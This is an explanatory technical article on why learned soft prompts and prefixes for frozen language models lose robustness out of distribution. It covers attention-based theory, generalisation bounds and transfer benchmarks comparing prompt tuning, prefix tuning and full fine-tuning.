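# Why learned soft prompts lose robustness outside their training data, and how regularisation and augmentation try to prevent it

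## What soft prompts are and how their robustness is measured

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors (lists of numbers) added before the input of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Engineers use soft prompts to adapt one large model to a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, without retraining the model or storing a second copy of it. Training adjusts the vectors to improve the model's results on a set of examples, and it can usually achieve a close fit to them.

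A soft prompt that works on film reviews may work badly on reviews of kitchen equipment, and it may worsen the model's answers to questions unrelated to reviews. Robustness is performance that holds up under such changes in input. Findings on the robustness of soft prompts seem contradictory, in good part because they depend on the baseline. Soft prompts often do better in a new domain than a model with all of its weights retrained, but they can do worse than an instruction in plain English or no prompt.

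### Tokens, embeddings and the next-token loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, by looking up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The model's layers transform these vectors and output a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities can be used for tasks such as sentiment analysis. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model receives the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and the classification depends on whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token.

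A prompt is the text a person supplies to get such a result. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, whether a person wrote them or a search algorithm found them.

Language models are trained to reduce the next-token loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the loss and changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. Full fine-tuning continues this process on examples of a task, starting from a trained model and allowing every weight to change. In a frozen model the weights stay fixed, but gradients still pass through it to update parameters outside it, such as a soft prompt.

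### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning learns a handful of vectors at the input of a frozen model. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) represents an input of n tokens as an n × e matrix X, where each row is a token embedding of length e. The soft prompt is a p × e matrix P. Stacking P above X gives a matrix [P; X] with p + n rows, which runs through the frozen model exactly as the embeddings of ordinary text would.

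Each training example pairs an input X with a desired output Y. Training looks for the P that makes the desired outputs as probable as possible:

maximise over P: the sum, over all training examples, of log Pr(Y | [P; X])

This is the next-token loss over the tokens of Y with the sign flipped. The gradient updates go to P alone.

A hard prompt fits the same formula, but every row of P must be a row of the model's embedding matrix. Prompt tuning drops this restriction, so the trained embedding need not correspond to any token in natural language, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) gives an example of each type for the same task. The hard prompt begins "Classify the news article as: Sports, Business, World, or Culture", and the soft prompt begins 0.12, −1.94. In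 the paper's experiments, a soft prompt is 20 trained vectors placed before the input to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

Soft prompts take very little storage. T5-XXL, the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, has 11 billion weights, and its embeddings are 4,096 numbers long. A soft prompt of five vectors therefore has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, or about one for every 540,000 weights in the model. Their standard prompt had 100 vectors, which is still over 20,000 times smaller than the model.

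Soft prompts are harder to train than their small size suggests. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) notes that training can have trouble converging and that the result depends on the learning rate and the vectors' starting values. The vectors can start as random values, copies of real word embeddings, or embeddings of the task's labels. Lester and colleagues found that this choice made a large difference for small models, with label embeddings working best, but that the differences disappeared at the size of T5-XXL.

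### Prefix tuning

Prefix tuning puts trained vectors at every layer of the frozen model as well as at the input. It relies on attention, which combines information from different positions in a text. Each attention layer compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from every earlier token, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value vector enters the result. A prefix is a set of extra keys and values that belong to no token. In *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), the activations at prefix positions come straight from a trainable matrix at every layer, and the frozen model computes all other activations as usual. Training maximises the log-probability of the desired output, as full fine-tuning does, but it can change only the prefix.

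Li and Liang found that training the matrix directly was unstable, so they generated it by passing a smaller matrix through a feedforward network, which they dropped after training.

A prefix has more trainable parameters than an input-layer prompt of the same length, because each position needs its own entries at each layer. Li and Liang trained about 250,000 parameters for GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million weights, to turn restaurant data into sentences. That is about five positions, since each position has a key and a value, each with 1,024 numbers, at each of 24 layers.

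In return, the prefix has more influence over the model. Li and Liang rank hard prompts as the least expressive option, followed by trained vectors at the embedding layer and then full prefixes. On the restaurant data, the full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written reference texts, while the best embedding-only version scored 62.2. Those results came from GPT-2 Medium, a small model. On the larger T5-XXL, Lester and colleagues found that training the embedding layer alone matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks.

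A more expressive soft prompt is not necessarily more robust, and may be less so. When Li and Liang lengthened the prefix past a threshold (10 positions for table-to-text generation and 200 for summarisation), training loss kept falling while test scores dipped slightly. This overfitting appeared without any change in the kind of input.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the use of prefix tuning has declined significantly. It also reports that prefix tuning performs worse than LoRA, which trains small low-rank changes to the weights, on three classification benchmarks when both methods add a similar number of parameters. Trained prefixes are also used to compress documents. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) studies Cartridges, which are trained keys and values that stand in for a long document so that the model need not process the whole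 text for every question. Cartridges are trained by context distillation, which pushes the model with the learned prefix to match the output probabilities of the same model given the text itself.

### What can change between training and use

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from it systematically. In a typical setup, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, train on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and use its held-out questions as ID data. Their OOD data are fifteen other question sets, drawn from sources such as Amazon reviews and medical articles.

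Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, define out-of-distribution (OOD) data by splitting the data distribution into p(x), how often each input x occurs, and p(y|x), how likely each output y is for that input. Data are OOD if either part differs from training. For soft prompts, it is useful to distinguish four practical situations.

One kind of shift keeps the task but changes the domain, for example from film reviews to reviews of kitchen equipment. In principle, only the input distribution p(x) changes, which Hupkes and colleagues call covariate shift. They concede that "domain" has no precise definition, and sometimes the correct label for the same text changes too. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

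The wording around the input can also change while the task and domain stay the same. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) tests this on IMDb film reviews by presenting the same sentiment question in a standard format, a question-and-answer format, and a format with "good" and "bad" as the labels. Models fine-tuned on the standard format kept their accuracy on all three. A soft prompt encounters the same kind of change whenever it was trained with one fixed template and its users write something else.

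New labels or a new task are a harsher change, because p(y|x) may differ too. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) tests new labels in image recognition, where a model matches pictures to short text prompts that contain class names. It splits the classes of 11 datasets in half, trains prompt vectors on one half and tests on the other. Ordinary trained vectors reach 63.22% accuracy on the unseen classes. A version that adapts the prompt to each image reaches 71.69%, which closes most of the gap to hand-written prompts.

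The right behaviour on a new task is not obvious. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the same sentence can be negative for sentiment analysis and positive for toxicity detection, and that a prompt which states the task in words removes the ambiguity. A person can rewrite a hard prompt when the task changes, but a soft prompt has no wording to rewrite, so its vectors keep pushing the model towards the old task.

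The last situation is the off-context query, a question unrelated to what the soft prompt or prefix was for, such as a question about Saturn after someone loads a Cartridge of a long report. The trained vectors should keep helping in the other three cases, but here the model should answer as it would have without them. Nothing in the training objectives above encourages this. The sum in prompt tuning runs over task examples only, and Laguna and colleagues make the same criticism of Cartridges, whose training loss covers only questions about the document.

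### Three baselines

A soft prompt's OOD score means little alone. Researchers compare it with one of three things, and each comparison answers a different question.

- Full fine-tuning uses the same training data and lets every weight move. The comparison shows whether freezing the model protects it from overfitting.
- A hard prompt leaves the model frozen too, but states the task in words. The comparison shows whether training the vectors cost some of the generality that a plain instruction has.
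- No prompt means the frozen model with the input alone. The comparison shows whether the soft prompt does damage. It suits off-context queries best, since those carry their own instruction, whereas a bare film review does not tell the model what to do with it.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose three methods get these accuracies, in per cent, on one task:

| Method (invented figures) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop |
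|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Soft prompt | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Hard prompt | 75 | 74 | 1 |

The soft prompt is more robust than full fine-tuning, scoring 10 points higher on OOD data at equal ID accuracy. But it is less robust than the hard prompt, which scores 4 points higher on OOD data and loses almost no accuracy between ID and OOD data. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons would mislead readers. The frozen model with no prompt scores 72 on the OOD data, so adding the soft prompt made the model worse there, even though it still beats full fine-tuning.

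A less robust prompt can still be more useful. If a share q of the inputs in real use is OOD, the soft prompt averages 90 − 20q and the hard prompt 75 − q. The soft prompt scores higher until q reaches about 0.79, so it is the better choice for anyone who expects mostly familiar inputs.

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both OOD accuracy and the gap between ID and OOD accuracy as measures of robustness. The two measures agree in the table, but they can disagree because a prompt that performs poorly on both kinds of data can still have a small gap. For example, a hard prompt that scored 60 on ID data and 59 on OOD data would have the smallest gap of the three, but its OOD accuracy would be 11 points lower than the soft prompt's.

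Awadalla and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring effective robustness. They plot each model's OOD performance against its ID performance and fit a trend to the fully fine-tuned models. A method's effective robustness is how far its OOD performance is above that trend. They compare against a trend because models with better ID scores also tend to have better OOD scores. In the invented example, the soft prompt scores 10 points higher on OOD data than a fine-tuned model with the same ID accuracy. Measuring the hard prompt's effective robustness would require the OOD score of a weaker fine-tuned model that gets 75 on ID data.

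Full fine-tuning therefore scores zero on this scale by definition. Awadalla and colleagues found that methods that train few parameters, including prefix tuning, were about as robust as full fine-tuning, while models that worked from instructions or a few examples in the prompt scored well above zero. The two founding papers also compared their methods with full fine-tuning and reported better transfer on most of their tests.

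The choice of baseline also affects summaries of the field. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of ways to adapt models, gives soft prompts a plus for generalisation, citing Lester and colleagues' comparison with full fine-tuning. The plus is fair against that baseline, but it doesn't show whether a written instruction would have done better.

For off-context queries, Laguna and colleagues use two reference points instead of full fine-tuning. They compare the learned prefix with the model given the full text on questions about the document, and with the model given no document on unrelated questions. They also use a more lenient standard, because an irrelevant document in plain text disturbs a model's answers somewhat too. They argue that a compressed prefix should at least not disturb them much more than the document it replaces.

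## Theory of what a soft prompt can change in a frozen model

A soft prompt can affect a frozen model's answer only through attention, and the way attention is computed tightly limits what a prompt can do within a single layer. It also suggests how a prompt that works well on its training data could outweigh an unfamiliar input.

### One attention head

An attention layer contains one or more heads, which have separate weights and work in parallel. Take one head and one token of the text. The head compares the token's query with the key at each position j and exponentiates the resulting score, which gives a positive number e_j. The token's attention to position j is that number's share of the total. The head's output t is the average of the value vectors v_j, weighted by attention:

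a_j = e_j / (e_1 + … + e_n)

t = a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n

Now add one prefix vector with exponentiated score e_0 and value v_0. The numbers e_1 to e_n stay the same, because each depends only on the text. The total grows by e_0, so the prefix takes a share g = e_0 / (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_n), and every content token's attention shrinks from a_j to (1 − g) a_j. As Petrov, Torr and Bibi show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), the new output is

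t′ = g v_0 + (1 − g) t

This is a weighted average of the old output and a fixed vector, v_0. The text influences g, which sets how far the output moves toward v_0, but doesn't change v_0 itself. The ratios of attention between words also stay the same, so a word that drew three times as much attention as another before still does.

Suppose two content tokens have exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, and the prefix has 4. The prefix takes 4/8, or 50%, of the attention. If the content tokens of an unfamiliar input match the query only weakly, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix still scores 4, the prefix takes 4/4.4, or about 91%.

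| Exponentiated scores (invented) | Token A | Token B | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1, no prefix | 75% | 25% | – |
| 3 and 1, prefix 4 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 and 0.1, prefix 4 | 6.8% | 2.3% | 91% |

Token A gets three times as much attention as token B in every row, but in the last row the text has almost no influence on the output. These numbers illustrate a possible mechanism and were not measured in a real model. The example assumes that the prefix keeps its high score on unfamiliar text. If its score fell to 0.4 along with the others, its share of attention would stay at 50%.

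*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for text prompts. If a prompt much longer than the answer gets the model to produce that answer to one query, it will do so almost as readily for any other query with the same length and last token. The length needed depends on the model, so the theorem does not cover a prompt of 20 trained vectors. But a trained vector can make up for length with a high score. In the formula above, one vector with an exponentiated score of 40 takes as much attention as ten vectors with exponentiated scores of 4 each.

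A prefix of p vectors could in principle push the output in p different directions, depending on how the token divides its attention among them. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly use this freedom, because the division of attention among the prefix positions stayed nearly constant whatever the input. They suspect that training places conflicting demands on each vector, which has to attract attention through its key and also set the direction through its value.

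### Deeper layers

The fixed ratios apply to one layer at a time. The prompt changes the first layer's output, so the second layer computes its queries and keys from changed inputs, and its attention ratios can differ from those of the model without a prompt.

Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. With a prefix in the first layer, the second layer's score between positions i and j splits into four parts: a constant, a part that depends on the text at i, a part that depends on the text at j, and the original score scaled down. The part for j lets a prefix make the model attend more to a certain kind of word from every position. None of the parts adds a new way of comparing the two positions, which full fine-tuning can do by changing the matrix that multiplies queries with keys.

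Between attention layers, real models also have feedforward layers, which transform each position separately and non-linearly. These layers complicate the effects of a prefix, and Petrov and colleagues leave open exactly which functions a prefix can make a deep network compute.

### What vectors can express and text cannot

In Li and Liang's ranking of text prompts, soft prompts and full prefixes, each method can express everything the previous one can, and more. Any soft prompt is equivalent to a prefix whose deeper-layer entries are the ones the model would compute at those positions, but some prefixes match no soft prompt. Limits proved for prefixes therefore also apply to soft prompts and text prompts.

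A single trained vector can draw more distinct completions from a frozen model than a single text token can. If a model always picks its most probable next token, a one-token text prompt can produce at most as many different completions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues tested one-token prompts on LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, and got 24,426 distinct completions. By varying a single trained vector, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token completions without searching exhaustively.

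Petrov and colleagues also designed a transformer in which one prompt vector controls the answer to every question. If questions and answers are one token long and the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^V ways to assign answers to questions. One text token can select at most V of these, but one vector can select any of them, because it works as a lookup table whose k-th entry stores the answer to question k. They stress that ordinary training does not produce networks that read prompts this way, and that anyone who already had the full table of answers would have nothing left to learn.

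### Selecting skills versus adding them

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of digits to test what a prefix can do in an ordinarily trained model. One model learned only to sort in ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Others learned four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so these models picked one more or less at random. The researchers then tried to tune prefixes for the trained tasks and for new ones.

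| Original training | Target task | With trained prefix | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort up | Sort down | 0% | 85% with full fine-tuning |
| Four tasks, 1 layer | Any one of the four | 90–98% | 22–25% with no prefix |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Sort up, then add 1 | 93% | 0% with no prefix |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Double histogram | 1% | 0% with no prefix |
| Four tasks, 4 layers | Double histogram | 0% | 92% with LoRA |

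The double histogram task replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. The task is easy enough for two layers with two heads, but it needs an attention pattern that none of the four original tasks needs. LoRA had the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix in that comparison, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the prefix's failure.

The model trained to sort digits in ascending order shows the cause most directly. Its single attention head attends to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning reversed this order, but a prefix could only reduce attention to all digits by the same proportion. When a model already had the needed skill, the fixed bias added by the prefix was enough to select it. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can elicit or combine skills from the original training but cannot teach a completely new one. They note that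 they mostly used toy problems and that large models learn far more complex behaviour.

They also see an advantage in this limitation, because a prefix that leaves the weights intact cannot destroy what the model knows. That is true once the prefix is removed, but an active prefix can still hurt performance on other tasks. In the one-layer model, each prefix reduced accuracy on the other three tasks from roughly 25% to between 0% and 1%. This loss matters more than the intact weights when a prompt stays loaded while users ask about other things.

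### A Bayesian view of the same limits

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar limits by a different argument. Training on many kinds of sequence pushes a network towards Bayesian prediction, in which it starts with a probability distribution over possible tasks and narrows it as tokens arrive. A prompt then works like evidence for one task. Given enough evidence, an ideal predictor can converge on any single task in its training mixture. It cannot converge on a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the mixture, and often cannot converge on a blend of several tasks.

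They tested this with coin flips. Networks first learned to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the optimal prediction for such coins is heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). The researchers then tuned prefixes for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A text prefix here is a row of made-up flips. Six flips with one head give a prediction of 0.25, and six with none give 0.125, so no row of six gives 0.2. A soft prompt of six vectors reached optimal prediction and beat the best row of six flips, which the researchers found by trying them all. It lost little accuracy on sequences four times as long as those it was tuned on.

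In the experiments, a soft prompt could not make the model predict flips from a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 80%, but fine-tuning the weights could. No set of flips can make an ideal predictor assign probability to both of these chances and none to the values between them.

The same rule shows how a prompt might do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt has the same effect as seeing 100 flips with 20 heads, so the ideal predictor starts by estimating the probability of heads at 21/102, or about 0.21. If the next 50 flips come from the 80% coin and include 40 heads, the estimate rises to only 61/152, or 0.40. Without the prompt it would be 41/52, or 0.79. Any strong evidence for one task slows the switch to another.

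Genewein and colleagues caution that soft prompts don't fully fit this picture. The vectors put the network into internal states that no ordinary input produces, and they could make even untrained networks predict well.

### Theorems that qualify the limits

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that one attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given the right prefix. The prefix vectors act as sample points that store the function's value at different places on the sphere. The head attends most to the points nearest the input and averages their values.

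In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov explains why this doesn't contradict the earlier result. The prefix still cannot change how content tokens attend to each other, but the construction works without that because the content tokens attend to the prefix. To guarantee an error of at most ε on a sphere of dimension m, the theorem uses a prefix whose length grows like ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). At m = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies that length by 2^378, a number with 114 digits. The bound may not be tight, so a much shorter prefix may be enough.

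The weights in that proof are hand-picked, and Petrov considers them unlikely to arise from training on real data. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, had already proved a universality result with a specially built transformer. They also proved that there are datasets a given single layer cannot memorise with a prompt of any length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that such constructions generally tell us little about the pretrained models people use.

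*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, August 2026) proves a theorem that doesn't need hand-picked weights. It considers a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights. With probability 1 over those weights, for any function in a broad class, roughly those without sudden jumps, some soft prompt makes the network approximate it. Each prompt vector stores one sample point and the function's value there, and solving linear equations gives these vectors without gradient descent.

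One obstacle is that the input token also attends to itself, which disturbs the average. Hsu and Lai fix this by adding a constant β to the score of every prompt vector, which shrinks the token's attention to itself, relative to its attention to the prompt vectors, by a factor of e^β. This deliberately takes the 91% example to its extreme, so the input contributes almost none of its own content and affects the answer only through which prompt vectors it attends to.

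The theorem covers only a single layer that takes one vector as input and outputs one number. Reducing the error requires a larger increase in prompt vectors when the inputs vary along more dimensions. For the smoothest functions in the class, halving the squared error takes about 3 times as many prompt vectors if the inputs vary along one dimension, and about 64 times as many if they vary along ten. The proof also sets β according to the size of the region the inputs come from, and its guarantee covers only that region.

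None of these proofs shows that gradient descent would find the prompt in a real model. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) makes this criticism of the 2024 theorem, which includes no optimisation or experiments. Together, the theorems show that the limit on what a soft prompt can express depends on the frozen weights. Nobody knows what that limit is for a large trained model.

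### What the training loss leaves open

The loss in prompt tuning covers only the training examples, so two prompts that give the same answers on those examples have the same loss, however much their answers differ on other inputs.

The attention head from earlier shows how such a difference could arise. Suppose the queries from film reviews all point in one direction, and the queries from legal questions all point in a perpendicular direction. The prefix's key has a component along each direction. Training on film reviews sets the first component so that the prefix's exponentiated score is 4. The second component, c, has no effect on any film review, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its initial value. On a legal question, the prefix's exponentiated score is e^c. If the content tokens' exponentiated scores are 3 and 1, the prefix takes 20% of the attention when c is 0 and 83% when c is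 3, even though both prompts have the same training loss.

In a real model, the queries from different kinds of text are not cleanly separated, so training a prompt on one kind also changes its behaviour on others. The training loss does not depend on whether these side effects are harmless or damaging, which is why some methods add a penalty on the attention that the prompt attracts.

Full fine-tuning on the same examples has the same gap in its loss. If the two methods differ in robustness, the cause must be what each can change or the path that training takes.

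### How many examples a prompt needs

Even for new inputs from the same source, good training results are no guarantee, because a search over many prompts may find one that suits the sample by luck. For text prompts, a bound on this luck follows from counting. Take a prompt chosen before anyone looks at the data, and test it on N random examples. The chance that its success rate on them differs from its true rate by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). A vocabulary of T tokens allows at most (T + 1)^L prompts of up to L tokens. Multiplying the two gives a limit on the chance that any of these prompts misleads. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

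N = [L ln(T + 1) + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

For 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, this comes to about 10,600 examples.

Yu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form by a different route, and a converse to go with it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the success rate on the sample and the true rate is, for every prompt of up to L tokens, at most

[√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))] / √N

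Here success means that the loss on an example stays below a chosen threshold. The constants are larger, so the same figures now require about 176,000 examples. With 1,000 examples the formula allows a gap of 1.3, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. Conversely, for some models and data, a prompt that is too long relative to the sample fits it perfectly and fails on almost all other examples. With 1,000 examples and the same vocabulary, 415 tokens are enough for a gap of at least 0.9. The sample therefore has to be large compared with the prompt's length. Li and Liang's longer prefixes, which fitted their training data better and the test data slightly worse, are consistent with this.

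*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) gave generalisation bounds for text prompts before Yu and colleagues published what they believe is the first such result for prompting. It used the PAC-Bayes method, which assigns each prompt a probability before anyone sees the data and gives tighter bounds for likelier prompts. The logarithm of one over the prompt's probability replaces the count L ln(T + 1). If each of the 20 tokens had a prior probability of 1 in 20, as might be the case for predictable English, the number of training examples needed in the counting example would fall from 10,600 to about 3,200. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors of this kind to get meaningful bounds from small samples.

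The counting argument does not work for soft prompts, because there are infinitely many possible vectors. Rounding makes the number finite but still too large for the argument to be useful. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each, stored at 32 bits per number, take up 2.6 million bits, compared with about 300 bits for 20 text tokens. The formula would then require about 91 million examples.

A generalisation bound also cannot depend on the number of vectors alone. A single vector can make the transformer that Petrov and colleagues designed answer every question in the sample correctly and all the others incorrectly. A useful bound would have to account for how smoothly the model responds to changes in the prompt, or for which vectors training tends to reach. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* says soft prompts are harder to analyse because the vectors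 are continuous and the model is non-linear. The review of earlier work in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that theorists have mostly studied what soft prompts can express, such as how long one must be to memorise a dataset. No one seems to have published generalisation bounds for soft prompts on full-size language models.

Such a bound would still not cover a change of domain, because all the bounds above assume that the training examples and the later inputs come from one distribution. When they don't, the strongest guarantee is a minimum accuracy based on how much the later inputs overlap with the training distribution. If a prompt is right on 95% of film reviews, and 80% of its inputs in use are film reviews of the same kind, it is right on at least 76% of all inputs, even if it fails on everything else. If none of the inputs are film reviews, the minimum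 is zero, and more film reviews in the training set will not raise it.

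## Benchmarks that train on one dataset and test on another

No theorem covers a change of domain, so researchers measure robustness by training a soft prompt on one dataset and testing it, without further training, on another that requires the same kind of answer. In 2021, soft prompts appeared more robust than full fine-tuning in such tests. Later tests added more datasets and other baselines. The advantage mostly shrank, and soft prompts sometimes did worse than hard prompts.

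### The 2021 results

The transfer tests in the two founding papers are history now, since they used T5 and GPT-2, which are several generations old.

Lester and colleagues trained on SQuAD and tested on six other question-answering datasets. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one. For both methods, they used SQuAD's validation questions to choose which version of the prompt or model to keep, so the new domains did not influence the choice.

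| Test set | Domain | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | School textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

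Prompt tuning and full fine-tuning tied on SQuAD, so neither had simply learned the task better. Prompt tuning scored higher on four of the six other datasets, averaging 71.7 across all six against 69.7 for full fine-tuning. That lead comes entirely from TextbookQA, without which the averages are 72.7 for prompt tuning and 72.8 for full fine-tuning. The TextbookQA result is probably not noise, because the gap is more than three times the larger of the two standard deviations (3.7 and 2.9), but it is only one dataset.

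Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning gained more over full fine-tuning when the test domain was further from Wikipedia. The results on TextbookQA and BioASQ fit that pattern. So does the result on DROP, which comes from Wikipedia like the training data, and where prompt tuning did worse. DuoRC does not fit, since its questions are about films and full fine-tuning did better on them.

They also tested transfer between two paraphrase tasks. QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora, labelled by whether they are duplicates, and MRPC contains pairs of sentences from the news, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. After training on QQP, prompt tuning reached 76.3% accuracy on MRPC and full fine-tuning reached 73.1%. After training on MRPC, the two methods did about equally well on QQP. Prompt tuning had higher accuracy (75.4% against 74.9%), and full fine-tuning had a higher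 F1 score (70.9 against 69.7).

Lester and colleagues' explanation is that a frozen model keeps its general knowledge of language. A soft prompt can influence how the model reads an input, but it has less scope to memorise particular words or accidental patterns in the training set. This is plausible, but the experiments only compared scores and did not test it. They also did not include a hard prompt. On SuperGLUE, Lester and colleagues had given their T5 models the hand-written prompts that worked for GPT-3, and the models scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. A hard prompt might therefore have done poorly in the transfer tests too, but the experiments did not check this.

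Li and Liang tested prefix tuning on new topics. In their WebNLG data, each fact is given as a subject, a property and an object, and the model turns these facts into sentences. Nine topics appear in the training data and five more appear only in the test. The comparison included adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. The scores in the table are BLEU, and the percentages are the share of parameters each method trained.

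| Model | Method | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Full fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Fine-tuning the top two layers | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Adapters (3%) | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Adapters (0.1%) | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Prefix tuning (0.1%) | 62.9 | 45.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | Full fine-tuning | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | Prefix tuning | 63.4 | 47.7 |
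| T5-Large | Full fine-tuning | 63.9 | 52.8 |

On GPT-2 Medium, prefix tuning scored 17.9 points higher than full fine-tuning on unseen topics. On GPT-2 Large the gap was only 4.6 points, mainly because full fine-tuning improved so much. The last row shows the best earlier result that Li and Liang list, from a fully fine-tuned T5-Large, which beat both prefix scores. The choice of pretrained model mattered about as much as the choice of training method.

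The table also gives some evidence about what helps a model handle unseen topics. Adapters, which leave all the original weights unchanged, did about as well as the prefix. Fine-tuning only the top two layers had the worst score on unseen topics, even though it leaves most of the weights unchanged. Li and Liang conclude that preserving the pretrained weights helps with new topics, but they call the reason an open question.

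Their last transfer test used summaries of BBC articles, scored by ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a human-written reference. After training on news and testing on sport, prefix tuning scored 31.5 and full fine-tuning 30.3. After training on world, UK and business news and testing on subjects such as health and technology, prefix tuning scored 31.5 and full fine-tuning 31.2. When the training and test articles covered the same subjects, full fine-tuning was ahead, by 37.3 to 36.1. Prefix tuning did worse on familiar inputs and better on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect from a robust method, though the differences are small.

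These results hold for prefixes below the length at which Li and Liang saw overfitting. Lester and colleagues saw a similar mild decline beyond 100 vectors on their larger models. Both observations come from in-distribution test data, so they don't show how length affects transfer.

### Question answering on sixteen datasets

Awadalla and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2022. They evaluated more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and fifteen out-of-distribution question sets, including all six that Lester and colleagues had used.

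They compared the models by effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) score lies above the trend for fully fine-tuned models at the same in-distribution (ID) score. The relation between ID and OOD scores is curved, so they converted each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes the relation nearly straight. For example, a score of 0.9 becomes 2.2 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.

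One study tested prefix tuning, LoRA and two kinds of adapter, all of which train few parameters, in two set-ups. In one, an extra output layer picks the start and end of the answer in the passage, and in the other the model writes out the answer. The methods were not noticeably more or less robust than training all the weights in either set-up. The study did not cover prompt tuning at the input layer. The method it calls prompt fine-tuning instead trains the model's weights to write the answer.

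This result can be reconciled with the 2021 figures. In the SQuAD comparison by Lester and colleagues, the in-distribution scores were equal, so the gap on the other datasets is a rough measure of effective robustness. That gap averaged 2 points, nearly all from one dataset. A single dataset has much less weight in an average over fifteen.

The models that did better than the trend worked from the question alone or from one or four solved SQuAD examples in the prompt. Their advantage was only relative, because the best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model working from examples, and about the same on the other fifteen sets. The example-based models were at a disadvantage, though, because Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens, which could remove the sentence that contained the answer.

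When Awadalla and colleagues trained GPT-type models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, more examples raised the SQuAD score but lowered effective robustness. These runs changed the models' weights, and the study did not repeat them with soft prompts. If the same holds for soft prompts, a prompt trained on a large dataset would be less robust, relative to its in-distribution score, than one trained on a few dozen examples.

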